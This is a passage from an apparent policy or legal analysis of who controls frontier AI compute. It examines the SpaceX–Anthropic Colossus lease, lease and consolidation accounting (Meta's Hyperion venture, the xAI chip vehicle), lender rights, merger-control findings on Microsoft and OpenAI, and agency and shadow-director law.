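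Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic* pointed out that SpaceX's filing at that point had not mentioned a six-month lease. The final prospectus, two weeks later, described an initial three months followed by a right to leave on 90 days' notice. Together these periods total about 180 days, so Musk seems to have included the notice period in the six months, even though he said "thereafter".

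The reports are right in substance, because SpaceX can withdraw the capacity by using a termination right that Anthropic also holds. Neither company's published terms define the off-ramp or give SpaceX a separate right to reclaim chips for its own models.

SpaceX has explained why it wanted the exit. In May, the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the agreements publicly. SpaceX replied that it did not need to, because its business did not substantially depend on them. In the letter, quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX claimed that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage of frontier compute, or used for its own models. This fits the earlier point that the power to cut off compute is greatest in a shortage.

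The letter may understate what eviction would cost SpaceX. An unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg later identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.03 billion. SpaceX would need to replace that income quickly after an eviction.

Neither side had given notice by 17 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). According to a summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts that circulated on X a few days earlier, the contract would not extend beyond mid-2027, but neither company confirmed this. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite.

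### Is it a lease?

The Colossus 1 deal has a good chance of passing the test for a lease. Anthropic has the whole site, so SpaceX has no other chips there to substitute and no other customer there shares the benefits. Anthropic also directs the use if the contract lets it choose its workloads, as would be normal. The result doesn't depend on whether the deal is called a "lease", as Musk calls it, or "cloud services", the term used in SpaceX's filings.

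It is less clear that the Colossus II part of the deal is a lease, because SpaceX trains its own Grok 5 model there. If SpaceX may decide which servers Anthropic gets and can profitably move Anthropic to different ones, that part is a service.

Even if both parts are leases, the accounts may show very little. Each company could leave the June agreements after about six months, and both standards let companies keep leases of 12 months or less off the balance sheet. Whether the lease was that short depends on what leaving would cost. SpaceX told the SEC that either party could terminate "without adverse contractual consequences". But American accounting rules also count losses outside the contract as penalties, and Anthropic's could be large. The investment-research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's chips would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, or roughly two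 and a half to four months' rent at the June price.

If a loss of that size counts as a penalty for Anthropic, only SpaceX can leave without penalty, and the lease arguably runs to 2029. The agreements could therefore be accounted for as a service, a short lease or a lease of about three years, depending on contract terms that SpaceX has not filed and on a judgement about moving costs. Anthropic's engineers would use the same machines in the same way in each case.

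Reuters reported that Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft, another of its suppliers, is non-cancelable unless Microsoft commits a material breach and fails to correct it. That binds Anthropic to pay but leaves open what Microsoft may do. Neither party can cancel the Broadcom leases except in a default, which gives a tenant much better protection against losing its chips.

### How much notice a training run needs

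Suppose L starts a training run that will take 120 days, and C can end the contract on 90 days' notice. If C gives notice on the first day, L loses the chips with 30 days of work left. If C waits until day 30 or later, L finishes in time, so the run is exposed only during its first 30 days. A 180-day run on the same terms would be exposed for 90 days, and at worst L would lose the chips halfway through.

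L wouldn't lose the completed work, because developers save copies of a model's weights during training. It could continue training elsewhere once it had found another cluster and adapted its software. With a 90-day notice period, L would be idle for 60 days if this took 150 days from the notice, but could move without a break if it took 60 days.

So L keeps control of its run if the notice period is at least as long as either the run itself or the time L needs to move it elsewhere. When chips are plentiful, a month or two might be enough. In a shortage, L can't count on being able to move, so it needs notice for the whole run plus some margin for hardware failures and restarts, or five to six months for a four-month run. Ninety days' notice is enough for a short run or for a developer with other compute available.

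Anthropic has more protection than this for now, because neither party can give notice before the initial periods end. Cape Fear Advisors puts the earliest exits at early April and the end of May 2027, while Infobae puts them at the end of April and the end of June. They seem to differ on whether the initial periods end at the start or the end of January and March. On the earlier dates, Anthropic could start a 120-day run and be sure of having the compute to finish it until about 2 December 2026 under the first agreement and about 30 January 2027 under the second. Once each initial period ends, it can be sure of only 90 days at a time.

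However, the Colossus capacity may not be used for much training. The Deep Dive reports that it would go mainly towards running Claude for subscribers. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* reports that Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding product, Claude Code, for paying users. Serving users has no end date, so the notice period would have to be long enough to find replacement chips.

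SpaceX's decision could also affect training elsewhere. Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to its prospectus, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If SpaceX took back chips used to answer users' questions, Anthropic might replace them with chips used for training. SpaceX could therefore delay a training run in another company's data centre without knowing that the run existed.

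Notice periods protect tenants only against termination without a reason. If a contract allows immediate suspension for a suspected breach, a landlord who claims to suspect one can suspend the tenant's access without giving six months' notice.

### A test built for debts

The standards' test is useful for assigning responsibility for a model, because whoever can decide what a cluster computes is an obvious candidate, and a better one than the company with legal title to the cluster. But the two boards wrote the test to show investors what companies owe. When the IASB issued IFRS 16, it estimated that listed companies had about $3.3 trillion of lease commitments, over 85% of which did not appear on their balance sheets.

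Lease accounting is meant to show what companies owe, so it can miss who controls frontier compute. A company may leave an 11-month lease off its balance sheet because the lease creates little long-term debt, although 11 months on a large enough cluster is plenty of time to train a frontier model. A developer that trains entirely on reserved or on-demand capacity may have no lease.

The amounts that companies report are also too coarse to link any party to a particular model. Anthropic disclosed about $900.9 billion of commitments in November 2026, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK. An investor can use that figure to judge whether Anthropic will be able to pay its bills, but not to work out which chips trained which version of Claude.

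The test also doesn't depend on who owns the customer that signed the contract. The accountant for K would reach the same answer about K's 125 servers whether K's shareholders were pension funds or P, the company on the Entity List.

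## Financing vehicles and power over an entity

C's lease gives C control over the use of V's chips, but V also has its own debts and must decide what to do with the chips after C has finished with them. Accountants use a second test to decide who controls a company. If C controls V, C must consolidate it, which means adding all of V's assets and debts to its own accounts as if the two were one business. Otherwise, C's accounts show its lease, its guarantee and its 20% stake, but not V's borrowing.

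Whoever holds most of the votes usually controls an ordinary company. Votes are a poor guide to who controls a financing vehicle, because its contracts may settle so much in advance that the shareholders have little left to vote on. US standard-setters wrote special rules for such vehicles in 2003, after the energy company Enron collapsed with large debts in entities it had not consolidated.

### Power and exposure

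The American rules are now part of ASC 810 and apply to variable interest entities (VIEs). An entity is a VIE if, among other things, its equity is too small to support its activities without further financial help, or if its shareholders as a group lack the powers, risks or rewards that owners normally have. A variable interest is a contractual, ownership or other financial interest that changes with the value of the entity's net assets, according to the definition reproduced in Deloitte's *4.3 Identifying a Variable Interest*. Shares are the obvious example, but a guarantee can also be a variable interest.

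A party must consolidate a variable interest entity if it has both the power to direct the activities that most significantly affect the entity's economic performance and an obligation to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the entity. Lenders, guarantors and shareholders may all meet the second condition, because each could lose a lot. At most one party can have the power, so most disputes are about who holds it. If unrelated parties must all agree on the important decisions, no party consolidates the entity.

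IFRS 10, which the IASB issued in 2011, applies one test of control to every kind of entity. An investor controls an entity if it has power over the entity, has exposure or rights to variable returns from the entity, and can use its power to affect those returns. The last condition separates a party acting for itself from an agent. A manager who makes every decision for a vehicle in return for an ordinary fee is probably acting as the investors' agent.

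The majority shareholder does not automatically control the entity under either test. IFRS 10 gives the example of an entity whose only assets are receivables, or money that customers owe. Collecting from customers who pay on time is routine, so managing defaults is the only activity that significantly affects returns. Whoever has the right to manage defaults has power over the entity, even if no customer has defaulted yet.

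ASC 810 has an example that is closer to a data centre. A vehicle buys a property, mostly with borrowed money, and leases it to a tenant that guarantees part of its future value. When the lease ends, the tenant must either buy the property at a fixed price or find another buyer. Outside investors hold the equity, but the tenant consolidates the vehicle because the tenant's upkeep and sale of the property both affect its value.

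### Meta's Hyperion data centre

The best-known dispute of this kind in AI concerns Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced a joint venture to own the campus, with 80% held by funds that the private-credit firm Blue Owl Capital manages and 20% by Meta. Each side pays its share of about $27 billion in development costs, which cover buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network infrastructure. The announcement does not list chips among these costs, so whoever controls the venture controls the site but not necessarily the computers in it.

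The Blue Owl funds paid in about $7 billion in cash. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings, and received about $3 billion back. Blue Owl's co-chief executives said their firm brought "substantial capital at scale" and experience supporting hyperscalers. Meta manages both the construction and the property.

Bond investors supply most of the money. According to TecnoAndroid's *Hyperion*, a company called Beignet Investor issued $27.3 billion of bonds, mainly to the asset manager PIMCO. Fortune (2025) reported that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them.

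Meta's leases are much shorter than this debt. Meta (2026) said in its report for the first quarter of 2026 that the leases would start in 2029 and run for four years each, with options to renew for up to 20 years in total. The initial commitment is about $12.31 billion, or roughly $3.1 billion a year. The bonds mature in about 24 years, according to Shin's *The growing financial risks from this AI boom*. Four years' rent alone would give investors little reason to lend for that long.

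A residual value guarantee fills much of the gap. If Meta ends a lease or declines to renew it during the first 16 years of operations, and certain other conditions are met, Meta must pay the venture the amount by which the property's value at the time falls below an agreed threshold. For example, if a property with a $5 billion threshold were worth $3 billion when Meta left, Meta would pay $2 billion. The thresholds total about $28 billion and fall over time. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that the guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders.

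Meta puts its maximum exposure to loss at $45.99 billion. About $3.3 billion of that is left for future funding after subtracting the guarantee, the initial rent and the $2.37 billion carrying value of Meta's stake. Meta owns 20% of the venture but could lose more than the development cost of the campus. Its exposure is clearly large enough for consolidation, so the dispute is about whether Meta also has power over the venture.

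Meta says it has no power to direct the decisions that most affect the venture's economic performance. In its view, these are decisions about remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties. Meta does not name the party that has this power, though the Blue Owl funds are the obvious candidate.

This is more reasonable than it may sound. While Meta is the tenant, the venture mostly collects rent, and small differences in how well the campus is run would barely change its income. The main uncertainty is how much a huge site built for one company would be worth to anyone else. Only four years of rent are guaranteed, so finding the next tenant could matter more than anything Meta's property managers do.

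But there are also good arguments that Meta has power over the venture. According to TecnoAndroid's summary of a Wall Street Journal analysis, Meta has a central operating role and bears risks from delays, design changes and unexpected construction costs. Construction is the venture's main business until 2029. Remarketing may never happen, and Meta largely decides whether it does, since it can keep renewing its leases for 20 years.

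The guarantee also weakens the link between making the remarketing decisions and bearing their results. If a poor choice of tenant reduced a property's value, Meta could have to cover much of the loss. Under ASC 810, exposure far out of proportion to a party's stated power, as Meta's clearly is, can be a sign that the party has more power than the contracts suggest, though this isn't conclusive.

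Another apparent weakness in Meta's position is less serious, because two judgements that seem to conflict could both be right. Meta counts only the first four years as its lease commitment, which suggests it isn't sure it will stay, yet it treats the guarantee as unlikely to cost it anything and records no liability for it. Suppose Meta thinks it 60% likely to renew, which is probably too low to count the later years as part of the lease. If there were an even chance that the property would be worth less than the threshold when Meta left, the overall chance of a payment would be only 20%.

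Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the decision not to consolidate but listed it as a "critical audit matter", a formal warning that part of an audit required especially difficult judgement. EY said it was especially challenging to assess which activities mattered most and whether Meta had the power to direct them. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) explains that the listing is not a qualification to the audit opinion, and that investors should read it as a sign of a borderline call.

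Others object to the result even if the rules permit it. New Constructs' *Closing A New Accounting Loophole Residual Value Guarantees* (2026) treats these guarantees as a way to keep major liabilities off the balance sheet, and IFR asks how something can be off the balance sheet when Meta is so clearly at risk. Meta discloses the $45.99 billion in the notes to its accounts, but an investor who looks only at its reported debt will miss it.

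IFR also doubted that other companies could use the structure as a template, since another auditor might decide a similar case differently. Meta has at least reused the ownership split. Verdict (2026) reports that BlackRock will own 80% of a new venture for a Meta campus in El Paso, Texas, and Meta 20%. In July 2026, Meta raised its investment in the Hyperion campus to more than $50 billion, according to *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+* (Deutscher, 2026).

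### The xAI vehicle and Google's guarantees

The vehicle that leases chips to xAI resembles V more closely, because it owns the computers themselves. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that xAI was raising about $20 billion through such a vehicle, with up to $7.5 billion in equity and up to $12.5 billion in debt. The vehicle would buy Nvidia chips for Colossus 2 and lease them to xAI for five years. The lenders would have a claim on the chips but not on xAI as a whole. Nvidia, which would supply the chips, also planned to invest up to $2 billion in the vehicle.

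In January 2026 the investment firm Apollo announced that its funds had led $3.5 billion of financing for Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund run by Valor Equity Partners. The money goes towards a $5.4 billion purchase of equipment for lease to xAI, which pays for upkeep and insurance as well as rent. Investors in a fund normally leave decisions about its assets to the manager, so Valor is more likely than Nvidia, one of the fund's investors, to decide what happens to the chips after xAI returns them.

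In the meantime, xAI is the vehicle's tenant, but it may not be the final user of every chip. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also rents capacity at Colossus II to Anthropic. If that capacity includes any of the vehicle's chips, Anthropic decides what they compute, even though it has no contract with the company that owns them.

Fluidstack is a neocloud that leases data-centre space from companies with a background in bitcoin mining. These landlords need to borrow to build, and lenders may doubt that a young company can pay rent for ten years or more, so Google agreed to guarantee part of Fluidstack's rent. At TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site in New York, Google's backing reached about $3.2 billion in August 2025. In return, Google received rights to buy shares that would bring its stake in TeraWulf to about 14%.

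Identifying the final user can take several announcements. TeraWulf named Fluidstack as its tenant, and the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in November 2025 that the site would house chips for Anthropic. By contrast, when another landlord, Hut 8, announced a 15-year lease to Fluidstack at River Bend in Louisiana in December 2025, it named Anthropic as the AI developer that the site would serve. At River Bend, Hut 8 owns the building, Fluidstack runs the cluster, Google backs the rent and Anthropic uses the compute.

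Google's guarantee exposes it to losses but doesn't by itself let it direct the landlord's business, so it is a weak basis for consolidating the landlord. It gives Google even less say over Anthropic's computing jobs. However, a guarantor can ask for the right to take over the lease if the tenant stops paying. With that right, Google could become the tenant after a default and would have to decide whether to keep serving Anthropic.

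### What lenders can do after a default

Lenders to a vehicle like V have limited power while it pays its debts. They may forbid it to sell the chips or borrow more without their consent, but accountants usually treat these as protective rights, like a landlord's right to inspect. If V misses a payment or breaks another important term of the loan, the lenders can demand the whole debt at once and enforce their claim on the collateral.

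In the United States, Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a secured lender take possession of equipment after a default, without going to court if it can do so peacefully. The lender may also disable the equipment in place, and can then sell or lease it on commercially reasonable terms. A bank with no experience in AI training could therefore gain the power to shut down the chips and choose who uses them next. Bankruptcy proceedings can delay this, and because V's chips are outside the United States, the lenders would probably also have to rely on local courts.

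Moving 16,000 chips is slow, and the chips lose value every month. At Epoch AI's price of $2 per chip-hour, 30 idle days would mean about $23 million in lost rent. Lenders may therefore prefer to take over V and leave the chips where they are. If V's shareholders have pledged their shares as collateral, the lenders can seize the shares, appoint new directors and collect C's rent. L might never hear about the change of control.

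Lenders can also bargain for "step-in" rights. These would require C to warn the lenders before ending its lease over a breach by V, and to give them time to fix the breach or appoint someone to perform V's duties. In return, C could ask the lenders to promise not to disturb its lease if they took over V. Without that promise, C might lose the chips because V had failed to pay its lenders, even if C had always paid its rent on time.

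A default by C is worse for the users, because L, R and K have no contract with V or its lenders. If C stops paying rent and V ends the lease, L could lose its 9,000 chips even though it has paid every bill, unless V and its lenders have agreed to honour C's contracts. The lenders might well appoint a new operator that kept L as a customer, to keep the income, but they could also give all the chips to a tenant that offered more. L should therefore want an agreement with V and its lenders as well as with C.

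IFR and Fortune treat Beignet Investor, the issuer of the Hyperion bonds, as the joint venture itself, whereas TecnoAndroid calls it a holding company. The difference affects what the lenders have a claim on. If Beignet only holds Blue Owl's 80% stake, bondholders who enforced their claim would probably get that stake rather than direct title to the buildings. On Meta's account of who has power over the venture, they might then gain the right to choose the next tenant.

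### Who controls V

Suppose V paid $480 million for its equipment. It borrowed $400 million and raised the rest from its shareholders, $64 million from F and $16 million from C. C also guarantees to cover up to $60 million of the shortfall if the equipment sells for less than $100 million after four years. If it sells for $70 million, C pays $30 million. If it sells for $20 million, C pays the full $60 million and V is still $20 million short of $100 million.

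V is probably a VIE, since lenders might not have advanced $400 million without C's guarantee. C could lose $76 million on its guarantee and shares together, while F, which holds four times as much equity, could lose only $64 million. As with Meta, whether C consolidates V depends on whether C has power over it.

Operating the site isn't enough to give C power over V. The lease fixes V's income for four years, and the chips' resale price at the end will depend far more on what newer chips can do than on how well C has maintained them. Union Pacific, an American railway company, has taken a similar position on leased equipment. According to Hudson Labs, the company maintains and operates the equipment but does not consolidate the vehicles that own it, because it does not control activities that could materially affect the equipment's value.

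The remaining decisions are whom to sell or lease the chips to after C's lease ends, and what to do if C stops paying. If F makes both decisions, F controls V. The shareholdings alone don't determine who makes them, and a few additional facts could change the conclusion about who controls V.

| Added fact | Likely controller of V |
|---|---|
| F alone chooses the next buyer or tenant | F |
| An outside manager chooses for an ordinary fee, and F alone can dismiss it at will | F |
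| C chooses the next buyer or tenant | C |
| C may buy the chips for much less than they are likely to be worth | More likely C |
| F and C must agree on every important decision | Neither alone |
| V defaults and its lenders take over those decisions | The lenders |

C's right to buy the chips below the market price would give C most of the gain if they held their value, and would leave F with little real choice about what happened to them. An option to buy at the market price would have neither effect.

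Even when it is clear who controls V, its debt may not appear on anyone else's balance sheet. Both sets of rules generally exempt investment funds from consolidating the companies they invest in, and let them report the value of their stake instead. If F qualifies, it can control V and still report only the value of its 80% stake. C would report its 20% stake, and only V's accounts would show the full $400 million debt.

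## Control of the company that runs the workloads

Whoever controls V can decide what happens to the chips when C's lease ends. Until then, L decides what 9,000 of them compute, so whoever directs L can choose those workloads. If C could direct L, it could do this without changing their contract. Company, merger and securities law all have tests for control of a company, but the tests require different degrees of power.

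### Levels of control over a company

A shareholder with more than half the votes normally controls a company, because it can appoint and remove the directors. A shareholder's votes need not be proportional to the money it invested. C owns 30% of L but has no votes, and a founder who owns 10% of a company may hold most of its votes through special shares.

De facto control is the practical ability to determine a company's policy without a majority of its votes. Suppose one shareholder has 40% of the votes and thousands of small investors have the rest. If only 70% of all votes are usually cast at meetings, the large shareholder casts about 57% of them and wins every ordinary resolution.

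UK merger law also recognises material influence, which is the ability to affect a company's policy materially without determining it. "Policy" here means how the company behaves in its markets, including its strategy and its ability to set and achieve commercial goals. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the UK, generally presumes that a shareholder with more than 25% of the votes has material influence. Such a shareholder can block special resolutions, for example to change the company's constitution. A smaller stake may be enough when combined with a board seat, a loan or an important supply contract.

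EU merger law has a single threshold for control, decisive influence, which can come from rights, contracts or any other means. A party that can veto a company's budget, business plan or choice of senior managers usually has decisive influence, because the other owners have to reach an agreement with it. The UK's CMA treats a veto as a way of exerting influence and requires more for de facto control, so a veto that gives a party control under EU law may give it only influence under UK law.

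The US Securities and Exchange Commission defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, or to cause their direction, through voting shares, by contract or otherwise. The definition has no percentage threshold, and a supplier could qualify through a contract or other means. In all three jurisdictions, having the power is enough, even if the party never uses it.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

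Competition authorities accept that a supplier could gain this kind of power over a customer. The European Commission's 2008 guidance on merger jurisdiction allows for it in exceptional circumstances, such as a very important long-term supply agreement combined with a structural link like a shareholding. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) states that an agreement to supply compute to a model developer could create or contribute to material influence or control, particularly if the supplier is exclusive.

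Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, when it invested its first $1 billion. On 8 December 2023, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating whether Microsoft had moved from material influence over OpenAI to de facto control. Shortly before, OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days with Microsoft's support.

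On 5 March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Microsoft had not gained de facto control of OpenAI. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by then, but it could not appoint a director, and its formal rights covered little beyond the usual protections for investors. The CMA considered Microsoft influential in the events around Sam Altman's dismissal and return, but not the driver of them. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice before the dismissal became public. It then offered jobs to Altman and OpenAI's staff, and he might not have returned without that support. But most of the staff also put pressure on the board by threatening to resign.

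The CMA's findings on compute are less favorable to Microsoft. It found that supplying OpenAI's compute gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure", which could weaken OpenAI's incentive to act independently. It also found effects on OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with certain companies that used other clouds, but the published text omits the cause. The CMA deleted most of its examples at the companies' request, so outsiders can't judge how often or how hard Microsoft applied this pressure.

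OpenAI's evidence to the CMA changed during the investigation. It first said that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control, and that OpenAI alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources among research and training, safety work, and commercial products. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs and gave examples of Microsoft using these potential levers. The companies were changing their compute arrangements around then, so OpenAI may have had a reason to stress its dependence. Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence since 2019.

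That acknowledgement helps to explain why the CMA had nothing to review. The CMA can normally refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation only within four months of the deal or of its material facts becoming public, so it was years too late to review Microsoft's acquisition of material influence. Only a later move to de facto control would have counted as a new merger, and the CMA found "a high degree of material influence" instead. OpenAI had obtained compute elsewhere, found new investors and pursued business with third parties, sometimes against Microsoft's interests. The CMA added that its lack of jurisdiction didn't mean that the partnership raised no competition concerns.

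The timing of the CMA's decision probably helped Microsoft. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up exclusivity over most of OpenAI's new compute in return for a right of first refusal, which required OpenAI to offer it the business first. It also allowed OpenAI to build extra capacity with others, mainly for research and training. The CMA gave particular weight to recent changes that had reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft. A decision in December 2024 would have been a closer call, even though the votes and board seats were much the same.

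Some critics suspected political pressure. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* notes that the decision came one day after the inquiry formally opened, and quotes Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove, who accused big technology companies of persuading the prime minister to "defang" the regulator. The one-day gap is weak evidence of political pressure, because the CMA had already been collecting documents for 15 months. The European Commission had decided in 2024, under its own test, that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control over OpenAI.

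### The terms that come with an investment

The CMA looked at one partnership, while the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its power to demand documents about three: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes and compares their terms but does not decide whether any of the cloud companies had control or had broken the law.

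In at least one partnership, the cloud company's executives had a right to consult with or advise the developer. At least one partnership also gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Staff thought these rights might let the cloud company influence the developer, but found that companies had used them to varying degrees. Microsoft briefly had a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. An observer hears about plans early, which helps a supplier that wants to object before the board decides.

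Exclusivity can also cover sales. At least one developer could not release a new model through its own API before the model was available on its partner's cloud, nor reserve a much better version for its direct customers. A clause like this can affect when the developer starts to earn money from a model, though it doesn't restrict what the developer trains.

The developers also promised to spend much of the investment on their investors' clouds. According to public reports collected by FTC staff, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud, not counting any commitment attached to the latest $4 billion of Amazon's investment. Google had invested $2.55 billion, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google.

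The FTC staff call this "circular spending". It can create partial exclusivity even if the contract allows other suppliers. If L has $1 billion to spend on compute and has promised $800 million of it to C, it has only $200 million left for other providers. L would then find it hard to move a large training run elsewhere.

Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from part of the report. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman a few days later. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) considered the report's significance uncertain because the new administration's emphasis on American AI dominance seemed to be changing the commission's priorities.

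The contracts have changed more than the law. The table combines the CMA's account with the terms Microsoft later announced (Microsoft 2025, 2026).

| Date of terms | Who could supply OpenAI's compute | Where OpenAI could offer its products |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Microsoft only, apart from waivers | Microsoft's Azure cloud only |
| January 2025 | Microsoft had first refusal on new capacity; others could supply the rest | API on Azure only |
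| October 2025 | Anyone; OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services | API on Azure, with an exception for US national security customers; other products on any cloud |
| April 2026 | Anyone; Microsoft stayed the primary cloud partner | All products on any cloud, normally on Azure first |

OpenAI has used this freedom to expand its dealings with Amazon. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud division, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI fell from about 27% in October 2025 to 24% in September 2026.

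Press accounts use "control" more loosely than the CMA does. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), citing the news site TechCrunch, reports that Microsoft gave up its control over OpenAI in October 2025. Seven months earlier, the regulator had found that Microsoft had only material influence over OpenAI, so by the CMA's definitions Microsoft had no de facto control to give up.

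### From dependence to control

One argument for treating a developer's main compute supplier as its controller starts from OpenAI's position before 2025. The supplier can seriously harm the developer by withholding capacity, or just by delivering new capacity late. The developer's managers know this, so they avoid plans the supplier would dislike, and the supplier ends up setting the developer's policy without having to give an order.

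Most of this is plausible, but a company that avoids what its supplier dislikes is not necessarily doing what the supplier wants. In early 2023 OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a possible collaboration with a company whose software competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration did not go ahead, for reasons that are unclear from the published decision. OpenAI did make a deal with Apple, and Microsoft seems to have been content with it. Even while Microsoft was its exclusive supplier, OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue. Microsoft apparently had the most influence over where and with whom OpenAI did business, and the least over what OpenAI used the chips to compute.

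Merger authorities have little reason to separate control over a developer's commercial decisions from control over its use of compute, because they want to know whether companies still compete as independent businesses. The difference matters when determining who directs frontier compute, because a supplier could dictate a developer's prices and sales channels without choosing any of its training runs.

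Renting from several suppliers weakens this hold, and the CMA gave significant weight to OpenAI's new freedom to do so. But suppose a developer rents equal amounts from three companies and loses one. It may still be able to serve its users with the remaining two-thirds, but it may be unable to finish its largest training run if only the lost supplier had a large enough cluster.

The supplier may also depend on its customer. OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's sales in the quarter to 30 September 2026, almost 11% of the total, and owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of the quarter, according to Infobae. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, notes that the $10 billion was more than Microsoft made from either Xbox or search and advertising. Microsoft doesn't disclose how much of it was payment for cloud services and how much was Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue.

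However, Microsoft would survive losing 11% of its sales more easily than OpenAI would survive losing its primary cloud partner. One cloud company in the FTC study reasoned that it could resell the infrastructure or use it internally if its partner could not pay. Microsoft also has a stake in Anthropic, another leading developer, and reported a $3.2 billion gain on that investment in its results for the quarter to June (Microsoft, 2026).

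Mutual dependence between the supplier and the developer mainly makes a complete cut-off unlikely. It protects the developer less against smaller forms of pressure, such as the supplier delaying its new chips by serving another customer first. The supplier may lose nothing by doing this, and the developer may struggle to prove that the delay was deliberate.

Contracts protect a developer best for the capacity it has already booked. OpenAI's demand quickly outgrew the 2023 agreement, and the companies had to sign further ones for more compute. A developer in this position has to ask its supplier for more capacity long before the old contract ends. The supplier can then ask for something in exchange without breaking any promise.

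Dependence on compute is therefore good evidence of material influence, but de facto control would normally require more, such as the supplier having votes or the right to appoint managers, or being the only possible source of compute for a developer that cannot afford another supplier.

### What C's stake in L amounts to

C owns a non-voting 30% stake in L, supplies most of L's compute and sells L's model. Two decisions by Britain's CMA suggest how it might assess this relationship. In November 2024 it found that Google, which reportedly holds non-voting shares in Anthropic, had not acquired material influence over the company. Amazon was also a major supplier to Anthropic. In contrast, the CMA found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI from its first investment, when it was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. C's position is somewhere between these cases.

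| Test | Does C meet it? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes | No | C buys or receives a majority of the votes |
| De facto control (UK) | Probably not | L has no other source of compute or money and in practice can't refuse C |
| Decisive influence (EU) | Probably not | C can veto L's budget, business plan or senior managers |
| Material influence (UK) | Quite possibly | L moves much of its work to other suppliers |
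| Power to direct management and policies (US securities law) | Probably not | A contract lets C choose L's managers or set its plans |

C's stake does most to support a finding of control under EU law, because the Commission's guidance on economic dependence calls for a structural link as well as a supply contract, and C has both. But L can still buy elsewhere, and nothing in the chain suggests that C has long-term control over L's strategy. If C's shares later gained voting rights, C would hold at least 30% of the votes, above the CMA's 25% threshold.

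Even if C were found to have material influence over L, L would still choose its own jobs. C could perhaps persuade L to launch its model on C's platform first, or to drop a partnership with C's rival. C would need much closer involvement to decide whether L next trains a coding model or a biology model.

### Acting for the company and instructing its board

A company can act only through people, so L also needs rules about who may commit its money and chips. In law, a person who acts on behalf of another party is an agent, and that party is the principal. An agent has actual authority when the principal has granted it, either expressly or by implication. For example, if L appoints someone head of infrastructure and the job plainly involves ordering servers, L has implicitly authorized that person to order them.

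Apparent authority arises when a principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that someone may act for it. In *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a company's board had let one director act as managing director without appointing him to the post. He hired architects, and the English Court of Appeal held that the company had to pay them.

Suppose L's rules let a team leader spend $1 million a month on compute, but she orders 2,000 H100s for 30 days from another cloud provider. At $2 an hour each, they cost $2.88 million. If L has given her a senior title and paid for similar orders before, it will probably have to pay for this one too, because the provider had no reason to know about her limit.

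A login is weaker evidence of authority. If an outsider steals the team leader's password, L has done nothing to suggest that the thief may act for it. Cloud contracts often make the customer responsible for whatever happens under its account, so L might still have to pay. But neither the bill nor the account name would show that L had lost control of the chips. Agency law is less useful for finding out who chose a job than for deciding who bears its cost.

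Someone with no formal position can also direct the whole board. Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, a shadow director is a person whose directions or instructions the directors are accustomed to following. Giving the board professional advice doesn't by itself make someone a shadow director. A shadow director can owe many of the same duties as an ordinary director and may face personal liability if the company fails.

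The shadow director test depends on whether directors habitually follow a party's instructions, whereas merger authorities ask what the party is able to do. If C could ruin L but has never told it what to do, C may have material influence but is not a shadow director. If L's directors have followed C's instructions about training runs for two years, C could well be a shadow director, even if they were free to refuse.

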